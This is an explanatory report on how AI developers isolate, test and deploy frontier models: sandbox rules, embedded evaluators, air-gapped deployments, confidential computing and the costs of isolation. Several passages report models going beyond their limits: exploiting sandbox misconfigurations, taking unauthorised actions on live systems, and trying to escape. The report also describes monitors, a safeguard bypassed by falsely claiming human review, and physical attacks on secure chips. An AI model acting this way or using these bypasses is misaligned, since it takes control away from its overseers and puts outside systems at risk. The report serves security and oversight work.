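- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it.
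- Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not, since it may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while the test runs. If the model goes beyond the written limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

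These rules closely address what went wrong in July, but the checks have other uses too. When Anthropic reviewed its recent tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

The default also has an exception for tests that need the internet. For these, Anthropic will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic will check that testers keep their promises. The rules also don't cover partners who also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, but for defensive work. Anthropic said it was preparing separate practices for them.

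### METR inside Anthropic

Even a well-protected account gives an evaluator access only to the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too little. It complains that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. By then staff may have been using the model for months. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. OpenAI has pointed out that it has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, but that doesn't let the testers examine its procedures.

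In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive it. Anthropic said that publishing some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

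Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to internal tools as close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

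METR's first assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Earlier in the year, four companies, including Anthropic, had given METR their most capable internal models for a study of misbehaviour by AI agents. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)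 says that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since details of how a company speeds up its research are more useful to rivals than examples of misbehaviour.

METR did publicly disagree with Anthropic, so it was not just repeating the company's view. Anthropic gave it the private version of the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

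Because readers can't check most of the evidence, they have to trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Under Anthropic's October criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, which addresses part of this criticism. The criteria don't remove the social ties, and a company can still end access that it grants voluntarily.

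### Four organisations inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

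| Organisation | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
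| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only |

The agreements control what the assessors can learn and publish. Apollo Research can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable.

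Transluce accepted a stricter limit and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and provides their devices, but pays no fee.

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Other researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, its assessors have to involve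 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

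OpenAI has a security reason for some of these limits. Slack messages contain many techniques that rivals want, and a list of approved employees reduces what a disloyal assessor could collect. But an employee who isn't on the list can't raise a concern with Apollo Research without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI could fix that problem and keep most of the protection by letting any employee contact the assessors privately about safety, while still restricting the assessors' access to documents and code.

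### Government testers

Governments can sometimes get deeper access than private evaluators. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also shared internal documents on how the safeguards worked and let the testers see the scores its filters gave each attempt.

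The testers found serious flaws. They could bypass an early filter by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request. Another attack hid harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that deeper access leads to better discoveries, although it did not compare the results with those of testers who had less access. The scores probably helped these testers improve their attacks.

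The account doesn't cover testing in classified facilities. Anthropic said in November 2024 that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment since April, to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. But that model was already public, so the test is weak evidence of how a lab would lend an unreleased one.

Government access also depends on the company's consent. ITPro carried a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

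### When protection makes a test misleading

Restricting access protects the model but can give outsiders a false picture of it. The company can record ten attempts and show the one that worked. In a live demonstration, staff can stick to questions they know the model answers well. Officials may leave impressed or reassured mainly because of what the presenters chose to show.

Isolation can also change how a model behaves. A model may recognise that an invented company on a closed network is a test, and Apollo Research lists awareness of being tested among the reasons short outside evaluations are inadequate. Anthropic thinks its test setup contributed to the July incidents, because telling Claude it had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

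Making a test more realistic can put other people at risk. In the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, evaluators deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. A closed sandbox would have protected those systems, but might not have shown how the model behaves online. Anthropic's rule is to allow internet access only if someone can reliably stop the model. This is a reasonable compromise as long as evaluators test the stopping mechanism first.

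More access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Transluce plans to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, so readers can judge how much the restrictions affected its conclusions.

A company could do something similar for the twenty officials without giving them any more access. The officials could submit some of their questions in sealed envelopes, which staff would open and run for the first time in front of everyone. The company would say which safeguards were on, which tools the model had and whether staff had rehearsed the rest of the demonstration. An evaluator already working inside the company could then put the same questions to the version that staff use every day, and tell the officials if the answers were very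 different.

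## Running closed models inside customers' air-gapped networks

Some customers can't send their data to a model's developer because the law or secrecy rules forbid it. A military command or a hospital may instead want the model brought to its data and run on a network with no outside connection, which vendors sell as air-gapped AI.

An air gap protects the customer's documents and questions, including from the developer, but running a closed model on the customer's network puts a complete copy of the weights on machines the developer doesn't run. The SL5 draft uses an air gap to keep the weights in a few guarded places, and each customer deployment adds another place to guard.

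Most models deployed this way are already sold in some form, so a thief would gain less from stealing one than from stealing an unreleased model. But a government that wanted an unreleased model for classified work would probably also ask to run it inside its own air-gapped network.

### Gemini in the customer's building

Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's services on machines outside Google's own data centres. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes a connected version, which runs on hardware that Google manages inside the customer's data centre, and an air-gapped version, which is fully isolated. Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, when the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media lists several Singapore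 government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters.

The weights are therefore in the customer's building, and the customer may own the machines too. Google Cloud lets buyers get the NVIDIA Blackwell systems that run Gemini through their usual suppliers. A third company can also run the model. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* describes the hosting company Cirrascale's offer to run Gemini for its clients, with a full air gap if they want one.

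Whoever controls the building can open the machines. To stop them from reading the model's weights, Google relies partly on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected processor.

### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's government clouds

In May 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Azure Government Top Secret cloud, after about 18 months of work, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024). In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Microsoft's William Chappell said that a system connected to the internet always has to defend against people probing it. At first the Defense Department could only test the model, because the government had not yet accredited it.

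In early 2025, Microsoft announced that its OpenAI service was authorised for US government data at every classification level, including in the Secret and Top Secret clouds (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft later expanded the AI available in both clouds, according to C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026).

Here the weights are on Microsoft's machines, so the agencies that use the model don't need a copy. This is safer for OpenAI than giving the files to each agency, because it deals with one experienced operator. OpenAI still has to trust Microsoft's staff and the isolation of a cloud it doesn't run.

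In February 2026, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments, with no models on "edge" devices, meaning equipment in the field. OpenAI runs and updates the safety software, and its security-cleared engineers and researchers stay involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check independently that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The announcement doesn't say whose cloud it is or who holds the weights.

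### What a lawsuit revealed about Claude

The clearest evidence on who controls a model inside a customer's air-gapped network comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. An official memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of military operations.

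Anthropic replied that it couldn't. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. The cloud provider and the department test each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. This evidence came from Anthropic. The government had strong reason to challenge it but didn't rebut it.

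The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August, but the dispute continued because the department had also acted under a second law. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then the military had mostly stopped using Claude. A senior official said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Users of the Maven military system now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

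### Eight agreements with undisclosed terms

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some mainly supply computing rather than models, so one company's weights may end up on another's machines.

The contract terms are not public. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had given Congress almost no details beyond permission for all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contracts and for the safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). She did not ask who holds the weights, who may copy them or what happens to them when a contract ends, though these questions matter just as much for the developers' own security.

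| Deployment | Who holds the weights | Who can inspect the running system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped product | The customer or a hosting company | Whoever runs the site, except for what confidential computing hides |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft's classified clouds | Microsoft | Microsoft and the government bodies that authorise the cloud |
| OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI, by its own account, through safety software and cleared staff |
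| Claude on classified networks | A cloud provider working for the government | The cloud provider and the department, but not Anthropic |
| The eight agreements of May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The department wanted several suppliers partly because it had depended on a single model. Having several makes sense for the military, but someone who broke into a classified network might then find several companies' models there.

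### How confidential computing works

A developer that doesn't control a customer's facility can try to control the chip that runs its model. The steps below show how a model with encrypted weights could run on a customer's machine without its administrator being able to read the weights. They follow the hardware requirements in the SL5 draft and the usual method of releasing a decryption key.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The host computer, which is the ordinary server around the chip, can't read this key, so the chip can use it to prove its identity.
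2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its basic software and records what it has loaded. It signs the record with a key tied to its identity. This proof is called attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks that the chip is genuine and that its software is on the approved list. If so, it sends the key for decrypting the weights, in a form that only that chip can open.
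4. The chip blocks the host from part of its memory and then decrypts the weights there. The user's question also arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it in the same protected area.
5. The chip encrypts the answer before it gives the host access to that memory again. The user's device then decrypts the answer.

If even one altered program is running on the chip, the record in step 2 won't match the approved list, and the weights stay encrypted. The method also protects the customer, because the machine's operator can't read the questions.

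An air gap makes step 3 harder because the chip can't contact the developer. Someone could carry the attestation record out and bring the key back on a drive. Or the developer could install a key server inside the customer's network, which would be quicker but would give a thief there a valuable target.

### How much it slows a model down

The protection slows question answering only modestly. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it reduced throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips by 4% to 8%. A customer that needed 100 chips without the protection would need roughly four to nine more with it. The reduction was smaller when the chip handled longer requests or more of them at once. On ordinary processors, the protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delay by up to 20%.

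Confidential computing can make training far slower, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data and have to encrypt all of it. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each training step on four protected chips took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. Chips that encrypt their links in dedicated hardware should do better. For now, confidential computing is much more practical for customers that only want answers from the model than for those that want to retrain it inside their air-gapped networks.

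### Where the protection fails

Today's chips aren't fully isolated from the host. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the kind on which Google offers Gemini, still depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights on the AI chip. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require the developer to trust the host processor.

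Approved software can also leak the model's weights. An attacker who controls the host might run permitted operations in an order that gradually reveals them, even though each operation is harmless alone. Existing chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Chips could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the developer could combine the operations into larger programs and check that those don't leak. Both methods need more work before developers can rely on them for a leading model.

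The most serious limit is physical access. Thiergart and colleagues note that vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, each using cheap equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory. The TEE.fail team spent less than $1,000 and obtained keys that processors use for attestation. With such keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one and receive the developer's decryption key.

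These attacks require physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack. But when the machine is behind a customer's air gap, the customer's staff have that access every day. Confidential computing protects the weights well against a curious administrator, but much less well against a customer, or a spy on its staff, with time alone in the server room. The SL5 draft proposes chips that detect tampering and possibly erase their secrets in response, but states that it is uncertain whether suitable chips will be available in time. Until they are, the developer also needs locks, cameras and rules against working alone.

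### Monitoring, repairs and withdrawal

A developer that runs a model on its own service can look for misuse, change a filter the same day and close an account. It loses most of these abilities when the model runs inside a customer's air-gapped network.

Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If an official used the model to plan a crime, or a spy used a stolen login, only the customer could notice. The customer could also train another model on as many of Claude Gov's answers as it liked.

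Repairs take longer because the developer has to supply a new model. A sworn Anthropic statement, summarised in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, compares this to a chef who can't change the recipe of a cake already served and has to bake another. The cloud provider and the department then inspect the new model, and the old one stays in use until the customer is satisfied. These checks protect the customer from a bad update, but they also leave a known flaw in place for longer.

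The ability to withdraw a model is the hardest control for a developer to restore. A developer can halt a model on its own systems, but Anthropic had no way to stop Claude on classified networks. When the department told its staff in March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, Anthropic could offer to help with the move. But taking a model out of service doesn't destroy every copy of its files, and a company without access can't check for leftover backups.

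### Getting some control back

Anthropic relied mainly on a contract. Its usage policy for the department banned certain uses, but the company had no technical way to enforce the ban. A contract can still deter a customer that cares about its reputation or might be taken to court. It does nothing to stop a thief inside the customer's organisation, because the thief hasn't signed it.

OpenAI argues that its design is stronger because it doesn't depend on usage policies alone. Its cleared staff could notice problems that nobody outside the network can see, and it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. This is an improvement if the staff have enough access, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Ending the contract also removes the model only if someone OpenAI trusts controls the machines.

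With confidential computing, the developer could instead issue decryption keys that expire after a month, so that a copy would stop working unless the customer's chips proved again that they were running approved software. A bank might accept this, but the Pentagon probably wouldn't, because a developer that can refuse to renew a key has nearly the same power to disable a model that the Pentagon feared in its memo. As a compromise, a third party trusted by both sides could hold the keys, with a long notice period before any refusal to renew them.

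Monitoring is easier to restore without alarming the customer. A cleared reviewer inside the network could read the risk scores and send the developer only the number of serious alerts and a description of any new weakness, so the developer would learn that its safeguards were failing without seeing a classified prompt. Contracts should also require an inventory of every copy of the model, including backups, and an independent witness when the customer destroys them.

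### When a customer's gap helps

Running a copy of the model at a customer's site can't make the developer's own copy any safer, so each new site adds to the overall risk of theft, just as each extra guest at a demonstration adds to the risk of a leak. Security also varies between sites, and a thief can target the weakest one.

The risk falls only if the deployment replaces something worse. One isolated cloud with a single operator would be a clear improvement if the government would otherwise insist on having the files on ordinary servers in several agencies. Or a developer could train a specialised model inside a classified facility and keep no copy itself. Since outside estimates put the leading companies at or just below SL3, a well-run Top Secret site might protect that model better than its maker could. But malware reached the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008, so the air gap would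 not make the model immune.

Government versions of a model may refuse fewer requests, because ordinary refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A thief would prefer a copy without those refusals, so a developer should guard it more strictly than the public model, even if the two are equally capable.

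The developer of an unreleased model should first ask whether the customer needs the model's files. If the work isn't classified, an endpoint restricted to named users gives the customer the same answers and lets the developer cut off access. If the work is classified, one copy in a government cloud is easier to defend than copies at several bases or contractors. The developer should refuse to put the model on hardware that the customer can open unobserved, at least until chips can withstand the attacks of 2025.

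## What isolation costs in money, time and usability

OpenAI and Anthropic both isolated their models more strictly in 2026, and the main drawback for both was lost time. Some of that time went to a one-time pause to repair their systems. Other drawbacks last as long as the new rules do, and those matter more to a company deciding whether to isolate a model permanently.

### The pauses and reassignments of 2026

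Most of these interruptions followed incidents in which models got online during tests or training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In pretraining, which comes earlier, the model learns from huge amounts of text.

| Company and start | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Development of most new product features | Until early summer for most teams |
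| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until 1 October |
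| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's summer pause, Fortune reported. The largest run restarted more than five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Many other workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a dollar figure.

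The September pause was shorter but broader. It included all tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, according to OpenAI, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, but the repairs weren't finished. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Weak isolation also created work for OpenAI, which had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

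In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. If the engineers were away for two to three months, Anthropic lost 25 to 38 person-years of product work, worth $13 million to $19 million at an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year. Not all of that time went to isolation, and the features they didn't build may have cost more in lost sales.

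On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the company's latest frontier model to address security. He said Anthropic had accepted "costly delays" to releases and internal use, and might wait longer if its security had not improved enough by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

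*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities. The project's model predicts a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The delay therefore does little to slow AI, but the estimate also suggests that a company can stop pretraining for six weeks of security work without falling far behind.

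Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected serious harm to the business.

### Costs that continue

Monitoring is the ongoing expense with the clearest published figure. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covers, so the company needs about 20 extra chips for every 100 running monitored agents. The overhead varies widely between tasks. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, and AI investigators, which use more computing, examine anything suspicious.

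An air gap would not remove this cost, because agents on a closed network can still attack the company's own machines. Confidential computing would add less overhead when a model answers questions, but much more during training.

Maintaining OpenAI's stored web is another permanent job, because someone has to collect the pages, keep them up to date and decide what to leave out. A model trained on stored pages also can't practise tasks that depend on a live site's response, such as making a booking, unless engineers build an imitation of the site.

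Importing data can take a lot of staff time. Suppose a company imports ten million documents into an SL5 network, and the screening software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewing those 10,000 documents at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks for one person. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also wrongly flag more documents.

The buildings need staff at all hours. For Red Zones, Thiergart and colleagues adopt the US government's rule that someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Guards therefore have to be on site or very close by. Keeping the required two authorised people in a Red Zone around the clock takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness or holidays.

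### Why training may have to stay in one place

A company may want to train one model across several sites because no single site has enough chips or electricity. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and the groups combine their results into one update to the model's weights. They do this at every step, and a step often takes only seconds.

The SL5 draft's one-facility enclaves and outgoing limits make it very difficult to train one model across several sites. Each update contains roughly one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the weights themselves. For the illustrative one-terabyte model, sending a single update from a site would take 93 days at a cap of one megabit per second. If a training step takes ten seconds, the chips produce 8,640 updates a day.

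Raising the cap would solve the problem for the researchers, but a link that can carry a terabyte every few seconds would let a thief copy the weights out just as quickly. Compressing the updates would help, but with the cap in place, even updates 100 times smaller would take almost a day each.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest one speculative alternative, which applies only to reinforcement learning. Each site would train separately during the day, and couriers would then exchange the updates on encrypted drives. This is more plausible for reinforcement learning than for pretraining because much of the work consists of the model attempting tasks, which the sites can do separately. But the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and Thiergart and colleagues present no evidence that the result would be as good.

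If the method doesn't work, a company at SL5 has to put enough chips and power for its largest training run in one place. It might have to build a new site even if its existing sites have enough combined capacity.

### A researcher's day on an isolated network

The example below describes a researcher's day in a Red Zone under the draft's rules. The times are rough estimates for a well-staffed site, since no company works this way yet.

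The researcher leaves a phone outside, passes through the double doors and logs in. For the day's experiment, the researcher needs an open-source software package. If the company keeps a checked copy inside the network, installation takes seconds. Otherwise an employee has to download the package in the staging area and screen it before moving it into the network. Running it inside the weight enclave also requires testing and a signature.

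By the afternoon the experiment has produced a chart. Colleagues at other terminals on the closed network can open it immediately, but before a colleague working from home can open it, someone has to check the file for anything sensitive and take it out under the company's transfer rules. If the result is too large for the enclave's outgoing limit, it can reach the rest of the closed network only on an encrypted drive.

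If a training run fails at night on a connected network, the engineer on call can log in from home. If it fails in the enclave, the engineer has to travel to a guarded building, where a second authorised person must also be present. If the fault is in code that runs in the enclave, the engineer can't experiment with it there, because the draft bans interactive coding. The corrected program needs testing and a new signature before it can run.

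| Task | Connected network | Isolated network | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a package already on the approved list | Seconds | Seconds | Nothing extra |
| Importing a new package | Minutes | Hours, or until the next day | Screening, and waiting for a reviewer |
| Sharing a chart with someone on the same network | Seconds | Seconds | Nothing extra |
| Sharing it with someone outside | Seconds | Hours | Checking and transferring the file |
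| Fixing a fault at night | Under an hour | Several hours | Travel, a second person, testing and signing |

Most of the added hours are spent waiting for people, so the company could avoid some of them by hiring more on-site staff. Suppose the failed run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Every idle hour costs $20,000, and a four-hour delay costs $80,000. Nine people to cover the site day and night, at an assumed $300,000 each, would cost $2.7 million a year. The company would recover this cost by preventing 135 idle hours a year, or about 11 a month. A company with larger clusters would recover it sooner.

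The US military found it hard to work without a convenient way to move data. It banned USB drives in November 2008, after the Agent.btz malware reached its classified networks, but began allowing them again in February 2010, as a last resort and under strict conditions. An AI company's staff will also have to move data, so the company should have an approved way to transfer files from the first day.

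### The price of a secure building

No company has built an SL5 data centre, so there is no actual cost to go by. The NSA's Utah data centre, finished in 2014, gives a rough idea of what a highly secure site can cost. It reportedly cost about $1.5 billion and was designed for 65 megawatts, or about $23 million per megawatt. But that total includes ordinary construction, so it doesn't show how much the security added, which is what an AI company needs to know.

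The company could find out fairly cheaply how much isolation adds to the cost of a building by asking builders to price the same hall twice, once as a normal data centre and once with the shielding, guarded entrances and alarmed conduits that the SL5 draft requires. It should do this before construction starts, because much of the shielding has to be installed with the walls.

Zero trust can cost much less because it mostly changes software and accounts in existing buildings. In 2021, a US government technology fund awarded three civilian agencies (the General Services Administration, the Department of Education and the Office of Personnel Management) about $60 million in total for zero-trust projects. The awards may not cover everything the agencies spent, and none of the agencies had to protect huge AI clusters. Still, the awards suggest that a leading AI company could afford the technology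 and that staff time and interrupted research are larger obstacles.

### When people work around the rules

Burdensome security rules can make a system less secure. NIST advises organisations not to require password changes on a fixed schedule, because people then tend to choose weaker passwords or make small, predictable changes. On an isolated network, a researcher who has to wait a day for every package might similarly ask for one very broad approval, or keep an old, vulnerable version because replacing it is too much trouble.

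Reviewers can also become a weak point. This spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and people had to review every task its monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say that overwork caused these mistakes, and the reviews concerned training quality, not isolation. But anyone who handles hundreds of imports or access requests faces the same temptation to approve them without careful checks.

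A service meant for convenience can weaken a boundary even when everyone follows the rules, as OpenAI's package service did in July. A company that removes such a service needs to give staff another quick way to get software, or they will press for exceptions.

Supporters of strict checks reply that good checks let people work faster. Anthropic's experience in August supports them. The company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, built an automatic classifier to catch models trying to escape, and restarted most of the work. Some tasks that needed manual review were still waiting at the end of the month. The classifier got researchers back to work sooner than manual review would have, though it didn't make the work faster than before the pause.

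The company can tell whether its checks are well designed by recording how long each request waits and how often staff ask for exceptions. If half the requests are for the same ten packages, it should approve those in advance. It should also record how many alarms are false. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, a detector that is often wrong would stop a lot of legitimate research, and people might get used to clearing alerts too easily.

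### The company that isolates alone

Even a company willing to accept the expense, delays and inconvenience of isolation may worry about its rivals. If isolation slows its research, a less careful competitor could release a better model first, win its customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive this kind of race to the bottom.

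The companies' behaviour in August fits that worry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. Both companies were slowing some work, but neither was stopping. Anthropic announced its own pretraining delay a little over three months later.

How far behind a company would fall depends on how much isolation slows its research. Estimates for a related proposal, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next, offer some guidance. Lifland estimates that if every leading company did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work would come about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026),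 in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the forecasting model from Lifland's project and found that superintelligence would come 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Moving each new model to an isolated network could have a similar effect if the move kept researchers from using the model for two weeks. But the estimates leave out the daily delays in importing software and fixing faults, which would continue after the move. Both estimates also use the same forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

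Theft would also erase a company's lead. Suppose the company is six months ahead of a rival that would catch up by stealing its weights, and isolation reduces the chance of a theft this year by 20 percentage points. On average, isolation then saves 1.2 months of lead (0.2 × 6). A 10% slowdown in research over the year would lose the same 1.2 months, so isolation is worth it for the company only if the slowdown is less than 10%. This calculation includes only the company's own lead. If a stolen model could help someone attack a hospital or build a weapon, the public would bear much of the damage, which is a good reason for governments to require more isolation than companies would choose.

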